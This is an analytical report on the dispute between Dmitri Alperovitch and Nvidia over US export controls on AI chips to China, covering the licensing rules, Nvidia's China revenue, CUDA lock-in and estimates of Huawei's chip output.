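# Dmitri Alperovitch and Nvidia on AI chip export controls: the arguments and the evidence

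## The two sides and the rules they dispute

Dmitri Alperovitch and Nvidia disagree about whether American companies should sell China the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The U.S. government has restricted those sales since October 2022. Alperovitch, who co-founded the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike and now chairs a think tank, wants no advanced AI chips to go to China. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has called the restrictions a failure and lobbied to loosen them. He got much of what he wanted in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip then one generation behind Nvidia's best. The government tightened its rules again in November 2026, and in early December members of Congress questioned Huang about Nvidia chips that smugglers had allegedly moved to China.

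### Alperovitch, Nvidia and their interests

Alperovitch grew up in the Soviet Union and came to the subject of China by investigating hacking. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting the China Challenge, With Dmitri Alperovitch*, an interview from April 2025, he described a call from Google in January 2010 about a break-in that had also hit dozens of other American companies. He traced it to the Chinese government and named the investigation Operation Aurora. A year later he briefed national security staff at the White House, where one official told him not to worry, because the Chinese could not innovate as long as they kept stealing. Alperovitch thought this was condescending and historically wrong. He pointed out that the Soviet Union stole the secrets of the atomic bomb and then designed a hydrogen bomb by itself. He takes much the same view of the chip trade, expecting a rival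 to use American technology for as long as it needs to and then replace it.

Alperovitch was CrowdStrike's chief technology officer and has advised the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the government's cybersecurity agency. His 2024 book, *World on the Brink*, describes a second Cold War in which China takes the place of the Soviet Union and Taiwan that of West Berlin. He co-founded and chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a non-profit think tank on geopolitics.

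Nvidia has an obvious interest in the dispute because it sells the chips. Huang has run the company since its founding in 1993, except for eleven days in November 2026. He resigned on the 12th amid a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Alperovitch, who opposes Nvidia on export controls, thinks the company has a further motive. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a December 2025 podcast episode, he said that Nvidia's largest American customers are designing their own chips, so Huang needs China and the Middle East to replace them. In the same episode, he complained that American buyers cannot get enough chips, so any shortage of customers is still in the future.

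His own interests are less clear. He told the podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, that he sits on the boards of "a number of companies", which he did not name, and that he urges them to judge their engineers partly by how much they use AI. This suggests that the companies use AI and would benefit if chips stayed plentiful at home, but the remark has too little detail to support much of a conclusion. Silverado is a non-profit, but that does not show who funds its work.

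### The chips and the licences

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally made for video games. Nvidia designs them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Data centres link thousands of them together, and people in this debate call the combined processing power "compute".

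A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, speeds up the flow of data by stacking memory chips right beside the processor. The United States bans the export of HBM to China as a separate product, but the H200 contains HBM. Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that selling the H200 therefore calls the memory ban into question.

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform, a set of tools and ready-made routines that developers have used to build AI software since 2007. Developers must rework code that relies on CUDA before it can run on another company's chips. Nvidia's supporters expect this work to keep Chinese developers using American hardware, an effect both camps call "addiction", but Alperovitch says large companies have switched in months.

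An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on applications for AI chips. Under a "presumption of denial", its officials assume they will refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits.

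### From the first controls to the H200

The rules of October 2022 set performance limits for chips going to China. A Commerce Department spokesperson said at the time that the purpose was to "keep advanced technologies out of the wrong hands" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Nvidia responded with slower versions of its products. The department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within them.

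In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well. This amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, largely for stock it could no longer sell. That summer the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again in return for 15% of the revenue.

Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the government would take 25%. That morning a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced the break-up of a network that smuggled H100 and H200 chips to China. Alperovitch complained to ChinaTalk that Beijing had not even asked for the concession and that Washington got nothing in return.

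The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the detailed terms in January 2026. It moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and it set two limits that a chip must meet to qualify. The first is that the chip's "total processing performance" must be below 21,000. This figure is roughly the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a figure of about 15,800 (990 × 16). The H20's figure is about 2,400, less than a sixth of that. The B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a figure of about 36,000 and so stays under the presumption of denial. The second limit is 6,500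 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor.

The exporter also has to certify a list of things about each sale:

- The chip was already on the American market when the rule came out, and sending it to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States.
- Its production for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users with similar or better chips.
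- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the application lists remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has checked the chips there, though it may test a sample from each batch.

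The laboratory check also helped the government raise revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and shipments from third countries still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) noted, so the chips have to pass through the United States instead of going straight to China. The government collects its share through a 25% import tariff when they enter the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An import duty avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

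Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang makes a similar argument.

The safeguards rely heavily on promises by the exporter and the Chinese buyer, and Alperovitch objects to this. *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), given to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that April, argues that Chinese law can compel any company in China to help the military and the intelligence services. On this view, a buyer's screening procedures offer little protection, even if the buyer is sincere. He singled out Tencent, the internet company, as a designated "military end user" and said nobody should sell it electronics of any kind. But the document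 he cites is the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which is separate from the list BIS uses to restrict exports to military users. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself bar a sale.

Washington approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee count reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Deliveries fell far short of the approved number. The first H200s arrived only in August 2026 because Beijing had its own restrictions, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them. By then the administration had issued another rule, on 16 November, aimed mainly at sales through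 Southeast Asia and at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

### What each side claims

Huang argues that the controls cost American companies revenue in one of the world's largest markets, where by his count Nvidia's share fell from 95% to 50% in about four years. He also says they pushed Huawei and other Chinese firms to develop their own chips faster, so the policy strengthens the competitors it was supposed to hold back. "The export control was a failure," he said in Taipei in May 2025, in remarks that Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025) reported. He added that China has half of the world's AI researchers, who will use Chinese chips if they cannot get enough of Nvidia's, and that he would rather have them working on American technology.

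Alperovitch testified, "There should be no licenses granted for advanced AI chips to China, period." His premise is that compute is what limits China. He told the committee that the United States and China both have talent and money, and quoted the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, who said that its problem had never been funding but the embargo on high-end chips. Alperovitch expects AI systems to speed up their own improvement at some point, and thinks the first country to get there may gain a lead that nobody can close. He compares selling China even second-rate chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the space race.

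The scope of that sentence depends on the word "advanced," for which the testimony gives no performance figure. The statement is also stricter than the AI Overwatch Act, which it endorses. As Alperovitch describes it, the bill would require notice to Congress before any such export and safeguards against military use, which implies that some exports could go ahead. He also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment because, he argues, a ban on finished chips means little if China can buy the machines to make them.

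Part of the disagreement is about the Chinese military. Schneider summarised Huang as arguing that the military will get the chips it needs anyway, and is too sophisticated to trust American technology with sensitive work. Alperovitch replied that the location of the chips matters a great deal, because Chinese agencies cannot run classified work on a rented data centre in Malaysia but can requisition chips from a private company at home. Beijing could plausibly do this, but Alperovitch offered no evidence in that exchange that it has. He also has a commercial aim that would remain even if military use could be ruled out. He said that he would "rather kneecap Chinese competitors" so that American companies can succeed.

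Huang and Alperovitch both expect China to make its own chips. Huang thinks American sales would slow this down by taking customers away from Huawei. Alperovitch thinks Xi Jinping will insist on domestic chips whatever Washington does, so sales only strengthen Chinese AI in the meantime. He has also mocked Nvidia's argument that export controls backfire, saying that if withholding technology only spurs a rival on, Huang ought to give CUDA to AMD, his main American competitor. But the cases differ, because keeping CUDA to itself helps Nvidia hold on to its customers, whereas an export ban takes customers away and leaves them looking for another supplier.

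### Allies, dissenters and the manner of the argument

Several people outside Nvidia make arguments similar to Huang's, including the investor Gavin Baker and Aaron Ginn of Hydra Host, which supplies GPU computing. Castro (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warned in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and benefit Chinese ones, and recommended targeted enforcement instead. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller, an academic who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that export controls backfire.

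David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was the best-known advocate of sales in the White House. His case ran into trouble early, because China cannot become dependent on chips it declines to buy. By mid-January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) had cited Sacks's own remark that China was "rejecting" the H200.

The industry is divided, roughly between those who sell Nvidia's chips and those waiting to buy them. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division backed the GAIN Act, a bill to give American customers the chance to buy chips before any went to China. Alperovitch called it "the ultimate 'America First' act" and credited Huang with killing it. Microsoft and Amazon also have an interest, since they cannot buy the chips that go to Alibaba. Mueller goes further and says that the leading American AI labs push for the controls because they want protection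 from Chinese competition.

Alperovitch makes his case publicly and often in personal terms. On ChinaTalk he said that Huang had pulled "the wool over the eyes" of officials, that his case was "knowingly false" and that "chips aren't cocaine". He was more formal before the House committee, where he mocked the idea of getting an adversary "addicted" to American technology but did not name Huang. Schneider invited Huang onto ChinaTalk to respond. The two men do not appear to have debated each other, and Huang does not seem to have answered Alperovitch by name. Huang gave his own fullest defence to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, the month of Alperovitch's testimony. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as telling Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

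## Company accounts and software practice: lost sales and dependence on Nvidia

Huang's case for selling to China begins with lost revenue, which can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 ban of April 2025, about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue for the quarter. It had expected to write off $5.5 billion, but it could reuse some of the materials. In May 2025 it estimated that it would also lose $8 billion of H20 sales over the next three months, when it expected revenue of $45 billion. The licence rule was therefore costing it about 15% of what it would otherwise have sold (8 ÷ 53).

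### The Chinese market in Nvidia's accounts

That May, Huang told analysts that a $50 billion Chinese market was effectively closed to American companies. The figure is his estimate of what Nvidia could sell there in a year if it were allowed to offer competitive chips. By October he was saying that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero.

Nvidia's annual report gives revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The figures below come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which copies the relevant table, and the percentages are calculated from them.

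| Fiscal year ending | Chinese customers | All customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia reported almost $20 billion in revenue from Chinese customers in a year when its market share in China supposedly fell to zero, partly because of how it counts revenue. During that year, it switched from sorting revenue by where it shipped the goods to sorting it by where the direct customer has its headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). If a Chinese company buys chips directly for a data centre in Malaysia, the sale now counts as Chinese. The figure also includes everything else Nvidia sells, such as graphics cards for games, and a few months of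 ordinary H20 sales at the start of the year.

Huang's "zero" referred to AI chips for data centres inside China, and it was nearly right at the time. In August, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received H20 licences but that it had not shipped anything under them. It sold only about $50 million of H20s the following quarter, according to a summary of the November call by VectorShift, an AI software company. Legal sales are also an incomplete measure of Nvidia's share, because they leave out chips smuggled into China.

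The table shows that Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the year to January 2025, well after the controls began, which suggests they did not shut the company out from the start. Nvidia may have been losing market share, as Huang says, but the market was growing fast enough for its sales to rise anyway. The damage came the following year, when Chinese revenue fell by $5.4 billion while revenue from everywhere else grew by 86%. If Chinese revenue had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $47 billion, which makes Huang's $50 billion estimate of the market look reasonable. Actual Chinese revenue was about $27 billion below that $47 billion, a loss equal to an eighth of Nvidia's total revenue that year.

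This is a crude estimate, but Nvidia's executive pay plan suggests something similar. The Energy Mag reported that the plan's highest revenue target for the year dropped from $190 billion to $160 billion after the H20 controls. Nvidia then beat even the original target, and the executives received their maximum payouts.

China has mattered even less to Nvidia's results in 2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales of Hopper chips to China brought in $2.4 billion, AsiaOne reported, or about 2% of the total. In the previous quarter, they made up less than 1% of data centre revenue, according to Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics industry. Nvidia had assumed in its forecast for the October quarter that it would sell no data centre AI processors in China. It has now stopped shipping the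 Hopper chips, and Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not explain why.

But Nvidia made that $2.4 billion in sales under tight restrictions, so the figure understates what an open market would be worth. Huang's $50 billion estimate works out to $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 11% of the latest quarter's revenue, and the market has probably grown since he made it. Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortfall, because it has held back many purchases of the H200, which the United States has been willing to license since the start of the year.

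### Lost sales and research

Some of Huang's allies argue that the loss goes beyond one year's revenue. ITIF, the think tank where Castro works, has long argued that chip companies pay for research out of their sales. Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so a company that loses a large market has less to spend on the next design, while its Chinese rival gains the customers and the money. Kress made a related point in November 2025, warning that Nvidia needs access to China to remain competitive (Fortune, 2025).

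The first half of this argument does not fit Nvidia well, because the company is not short of money for research. Its operating expenses, which include all its research, were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter. That quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses, and in September its board approved a further $150 billion of buybacks. This half of the argument may fit smaller firms better, or firms that depend more on China. The second half, about Chinese rivals gaining customers, holds regardless of how much money Nvidia has.

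### Scarce chips and the GAIN AI Act

Alperovitch answers the revenue claim by arguing that American demand already exceeds supply. If Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, a chip sold to China is one that another customer does not get, and Nvidia loses little by selling it elsewhere. He told ChinaTalk that government agencies had complained to him about not getting enough chips to run AI models. If he is right, the $27 billion loss estimate is too high, because Nvidia would have had to divert many of those chips from other customers to sell them to China.

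There is good evidence of a shortage. According to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call, the cloud companies were "sold out" and Nvidia's existing chips were in full use. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* in August 2026, Nvidia put capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at nearly $800 billion for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027. It also said that Amazon's cloud division would install two million more Nvidia GPUs over about two years. Huang told Patel in *Jensen Huang*, the podcast interview of April 2026, that demand exceeded supply throughout the industry and that this was a good condition to be in.

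American buyers may not want the chips that China would get. Huang said that the United States is short of electricity, and a data centre with limited power does best to use the newest chips. He claims that Blackwell is up to fifty times as energy-efficient as Hopper. He also says China has power to spare, so an H200 may be worth more to a Chinese buyer than to an American one. That strengthens the commercial case for the sale, but it also makes the chip more useful to Chinese AI, which worries Alperovitch.

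Making H200s could reduce the supply of other chips for American customers, even if nobody in America wanted an H200. TSMC makes the H200, a Hopper chip, with a process closely related to the one it uses for Blackwell chips, so production of one can take up factory space that could be used for the other. The conflict should ease as Nvidia moves to its next generation, Rubin, which uses a newer process. Huang also expects any bottleneck in chip production to clear within two or three years. That would remove Alperovitch's argument about scarcity but not his argument about the Chinese military.

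Reuters reported, in a story AsiaOne carried in November 2026, that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If that is right, some of the supply is going to waste, which would be the worst outcome for everyone because the chips would help neither American customers nor Chinese ones. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Its licensed sales to China over the two most recent quarters come to at most $3.3 billion, or $5,500 for each stored chip, and an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sold or the estimate is too high.

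The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which Microsoft and Amazon backed, would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other countries of concern. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. Alperovitch stressed that the act would not have cut China off completely. It was therefore weaker than the ban he called for in his testimony, and would have allowed the sales he opposes if supply had caught up with demand.

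Huang answers that American labs already come first. He told Patel that Nvidia tells them about new products before anyone else, gives them "the first chance to buy", and even invests in those that cannot afford the products. If so, the act would mostly have required what Nvidia already does, and it is hard to see why the company opposed it so strongly. One possible explanation is that a legal right to go first could let American cloud companies hold up sales to their Chinese competitors. Huang was also talking about Nvidia's newest chips, whereas the act would have covered older ones such as the H200.

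The January 2026 licensing rule requires a promise not to delay American orders, but it does not give American buyers a right to the chips.

Nvidia's loss does not measure the country's loss. If the controls send chips to American buyers who would otherwise have waited or paid more, those buyers gain, but Nvidia's accounts do not record that gain or any effect on Chinese AI. Huang asked Patel why one layer of the AI industry should lose a whole market for the benefit of another, and wanted him to admit that every additional sale helps American technology. Patel would not, because the same chips could help China train models that break into American software. A single sale could easily have both effects.

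### Why Nvidia expects developers to stay

Huang's longer-term argument is about developers. Developers write software for widely used hardware, and he says that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use. The more software they write for those GPUs, the more useful the GPUs become, which attracts more developers. He compares this to x86, the instruction set that most PCs and servers have used for decades, and to Arm, which nearly all smartphones use. Both have been very hard to displace. He estimates that half of the world's AI developers are in China, so he thinks that pushing them onto Huawei's platform gives a rival half of the people who make a platform valuable.

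He is especially worried about open models, which anyone can download and run. Many of them come from China. Engineers can tune a model for a particular chip by writing low-level routines that suit the chip's memory and the links between processors. The model may then run slowly on another chip until somebody redoes the work. If the best open models ran best on Huawei's chips, he argues, customers in the Middle East and the developing world would buy those chips to run them. He said that a DeepSeek model appearing on Huawei's chips first would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

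Alperovitch thinks this is nonsense. He points out that Anthropic reportedly trained its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, and that Google trained Gemini on its own TPU chips. He said that companies made such switches in months and that rewriting the software is "a trivial task" now that AI can do it. Once Huawei's chips catch up, he expects Chinese companies to leave Nvidia in days or weeks. They would have commercial as well as political reasons, since nobody likes to depend on a single expensive supplier. He compared Nvidia's plan to selling China Ford cars in the hope that it would never want another make. When Patel put a similar objection to Huang, using Tesla and the iPhone as examples, Huang replied that people can switch car brands from one day to the next, but not computing platforms.

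### How hard it is to leave CUDA

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is closer to Alperovitch's view. Its *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) accepts that Nvidia's software and networking equipment give engineers a strong reason to stay. But it compares a chip to a generator, which the buyer can run without the manufacturer and later replace, whereas a power company controls the supply every day. Schneider made much the same point on ChinaTalk. He said that selling China the American "stack" would mean selling it Western models running on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud, and that Nvidia was selling only the lowest layer.

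CNAS also uses Anthropic and Google as its main examples. They show that a leading lab can do most of its work without CUDA, but they are weak evidence that it can switch in months. Google started using TPUs in its data centres in 2015 and has spent years building software for them. Anthropic had help from Amazon, one of its largest investors, which wanted Trainium to succeed. Anthropic also still uses some Nvidia GPUs, according to CNAS. When Patel raised the same examples, Huang said that changing chips takes "a lot of work", and this evidence supports him.

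Most developers do not have Anthropic's resources. Many write in PyTorch, a programming framework that handles most of the instructions to the chip, and a standard model may need few changes to run on a new chip if the chip's maker has supported PyTorch well. Custom routines and other people's libraries that work only on CUDA are harder to move. Huang told Patel that developers on a mature platform can usually assume a fault is in their own code, which makes it much quicker to find. A start-up or a university group might well stay with Nvidia to avoid these problems, whatever Google does.

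But small developers do not buy most of the chips. Patel noted that about 60% of Nvidia's revenue comes from five very large cloud companies, which have the resources to write their own low-level software. So do the main customers in China. The ten companies that the US government approved to buy the H200 include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all of which have large engineering teams. Lock-in is therefore weakest among the customers who spend the most. The Chinese companies have also seen the US government ban, permit and tax these sales within a single year, and Schneider doubted that they would stake their future on a supplier they could lose because of one social media post.

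Chinese companies' attempts to leave Nvidia have had mixed results. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and run into repeated failures. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for running the finished model. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing company, announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend, though that is a much smaller job than training a leading language model. Training is harder to move to new chips than running a finished model, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks and a fault in a few can stop the whole run. Alperovitch's "days or weeks" may be a realistic time to switch chips for running an existing model. DeepSeek's experience suggests that switching for training takes much longer, though AI coding tools should reduce the time.

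If CUDA is as hard to leave as Huang says, cutting China off does real damage to it in the short run, because its developers have to rebuild their software while American labs carry on. The harm to the United States comes later, when those developers have finished the work and have little reason to return to CUDA. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive, as Alperovitch does, could accept Huang's whole account of lock-in and still favour the controls.

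Alperovitch's position has a similar problem. If switching is easy, no software barrier will hold Chinese companies back once Huawei can supply enough good chips, and the controls will then achieve very little. He does not seem to dispute this, since he says Ascend will eventually catch up. His argument therefore supports a ban only as a way to delay Chinese companies, and the length of the delay depends on Huawei's factories.

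## Production estimates and Chinese policy: did the controls speed up Huawei?

Huawei announced the Ascend 910, its first chip for training AI models, in 2018, four years before Washington restricted Nvidia's sales to China. The controls therefore did not start Huawei's AI chip business. Huang claims they made it grow faster than it would have if Chinese companies had been free to buy from Nvidia.

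### How a ban could help Huawei

Huang told Patel that Chinese companies had preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better and easier to program. After Washington cut off access to the better chips, he argued, orders that would have gone to Nvidia went to Chinese suppliers, and Chinese developers turned to Chinese hardware. "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," he said. He pointed to Huawei's record year and to the many Chinese chip companies that had gone public. In May 2026 he said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and had begun to export its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

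Other sources also point to the role of the Chinese state. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes China's drive for independence from Western chips as a response to the controls. Chinese experts made a similar case in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), though Global Times is a state newspaper and the Chinese government would like the controls lifted whether or not they backfire.

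Huawei's sales have grown. It expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a partisan newsletter article. Nvidia takes in that much in about ten days. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He was relying on Huawei's own data, and Nvidia could sell very little there at the time.

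Huang's account is incomplete because Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), the company admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up. When a rival leaves the market, a company that already sells everything it makes cannot sell more chips that year, but it can charge higher prices and build new factories with more confidence that the output will sell. If the controls helped Huawei, they probably helped mostly in this slower way.

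Alperovitch's main reply is that Xi Jinping would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. The dates partly support him, since China had this goal before the controls. It set up its main state fund for chip investment in 2014, with a little over $20 billion, and in 2015 it adopted a target of making 70% of its own chips by 2025, which it missed. But spending has risen since the controls began. The third round of the fund, in May 2024, was worth $47 billion, more than twice the first. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, now leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for 70% self-sufficiency by 2028.

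Alperovitch's joke about Nvidia giving CUDA to AMD is a useful comparison. AMD could not use CUDA, so it built its own platform, ROCm, which still trails far behind after about ten years. Being denied CUDA pushed AMD to develop an alternative, but it also made that work slow and expensive.

### How many chips Huawei makes

When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered "millions". Most estimates of finished chips are much lower. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, has the most detailed public comparison. For 2025, it cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for all of China, and a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing,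 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. The 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, uses two dies. Huang may have been counting dies, or smaller chips, or more than one year.

McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company makes by each chip's "total processing performance," the measure used in the export rules. His median case for Huawei uses the highest public estimate for 2025 and assumes rapid growth, and his aggressive case doubles the median case.

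| Year | Huawei, median | Huawei, aggressive | Nvidia | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

A rough calculation gives a similar result for 2025. On paper, a 910C has about 80% of the H200's processing performance, or about 12,600, so 400,000 of them come to about 5 billion. If four-fifths of Nvidia's chips were B200s and the rest H200s, Nvidia's total was about 144 billion. Huawei's total would then be 3.5% of Nvidia's, close to McGuire's median estimate of just under 3%.

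Huawei's share falls even as its output grows, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip, then five times as powerful as Huawei's best, to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. The Ascend 950 chips that Huawei planned for 2026 were weaker than the 910C by this measure.

McGuire is not a neutral source, because he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, as ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* notes. His figures for 2026 and 2027 are also forecasts. He left out other companies, but adding them would probably widen the gap. He estimates that Google's chips provide about a third as much compute as Nvidia's, while Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, would add about 12% to Huawei's total. His conclusion would hold even if Huang is right about "millions", since two million Huawei chips in 2026 would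 still amount to 4% of Nvidia's output.

The later evidence is mixed. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest chips in a year, less than 1% of its American competitors' computing capacity. But Peddie reported that Huawei has announced it will release the training version of its Ascend 960 three quarters earlier than planned. McGuire had expected the 960 to be the first Huawei chip to beat the H200, in the last quarter of 2027, so it could now arrive early that year. Huawei may still miss the new date, and Peddie warned that some of the numbers lacked a datasheet.

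Memory may be the tighter limit. Huang told Patel that China has "plenty" of HBM2, an older generation that moves data much more slowly than the memory on Nvidia's current chips. But no Chinese memory maker was mass-producing any kind of HBM in November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with its own HBM but has not said who manufactures it.

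TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls, so some of the Ascend chips that Huang cites as proof of Chinese manufacturing may contain dies made in Taiwan.

Huang also said that China has so much electricity that it can link four or ten times as many older chips together and ignore the waste. Huawei does sell such a system, the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its 910C chips. On paper, it outperforms an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips while using about four times the power. But China would also need the extra chips, which spare electricity does not provide. Even in his aggressive case, McGuire projected that Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable racks from Nvidia.

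Huang also told Patel that 7-nanometre chips, the most advanced that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can make in quantity, "are essentially Hopper". But Nvidia's last 7-nanometre chip was the A100 of 2020, a generation before Hopper. Huawei gets near Hopper's performance on paper by putting two dies in one package, which uses up its scarce supply of dies twice as fast.

### A million H200s in Huawei chips

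Patel estimated that a 910C has between a third and a half of the performance of an H200, so a million H200s would match two to three million 910Cs. In McGuire's median case, Huawei would need two to three years to make that many 910Cs at its 2026 production rate, or five to seven and a half years at its 2025 rate. In the aggressive case, it would need 12 to 18 months.

Patel's ratio is probably too low. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, which has the same processing power as an H200 but less memory bandwidth. At that ratio, a million H200s equal about 1.7 million 910Cs, which is still more than the median estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. Huang replied to Patel that "they use twice as many," but that depends on Huawei being able to make enough chips.

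Comparing chip counts can also make the case for controls look stronger than it is. In the Washington Examiner article *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*, a former Senate candidate compared Huawei's 200,000 chips in 2025 with the roughly one million weakened Nvidia chips that China imported legally in 2024. If the Nvidia chips were mostly H20s, both groups had nearly the same total processing power, since an H20 has less than a fifth of the processing power of a 910C. The H20s were still far more useful for running finished models, because each one moves data faster than a 910C and there were five times as many.

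McGuire warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual exports have been far smaller. Based on Nvidia's accounts, licensed Hopper sales this year are at most $3.3 billion, or about 110,000 chips at $30,000 each. That many chips would replace two to four months of Huawei's median output.

### Whether China is short of compute

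Supporters of the controls most like to cite the remark about the chip embargo by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Alperovitch also quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek needs "twice the computing power to achieve the same results", and attributed this to the company's lack of access to the best technology. But in the 2024 interview that quote comes from, Liang was comparing Chinese and foreign model design and training methods, not the quality of the chips. The second remark still helps Alperovitch's case a little, because a chip shortage hurts a lab more if its methods are less efficient.

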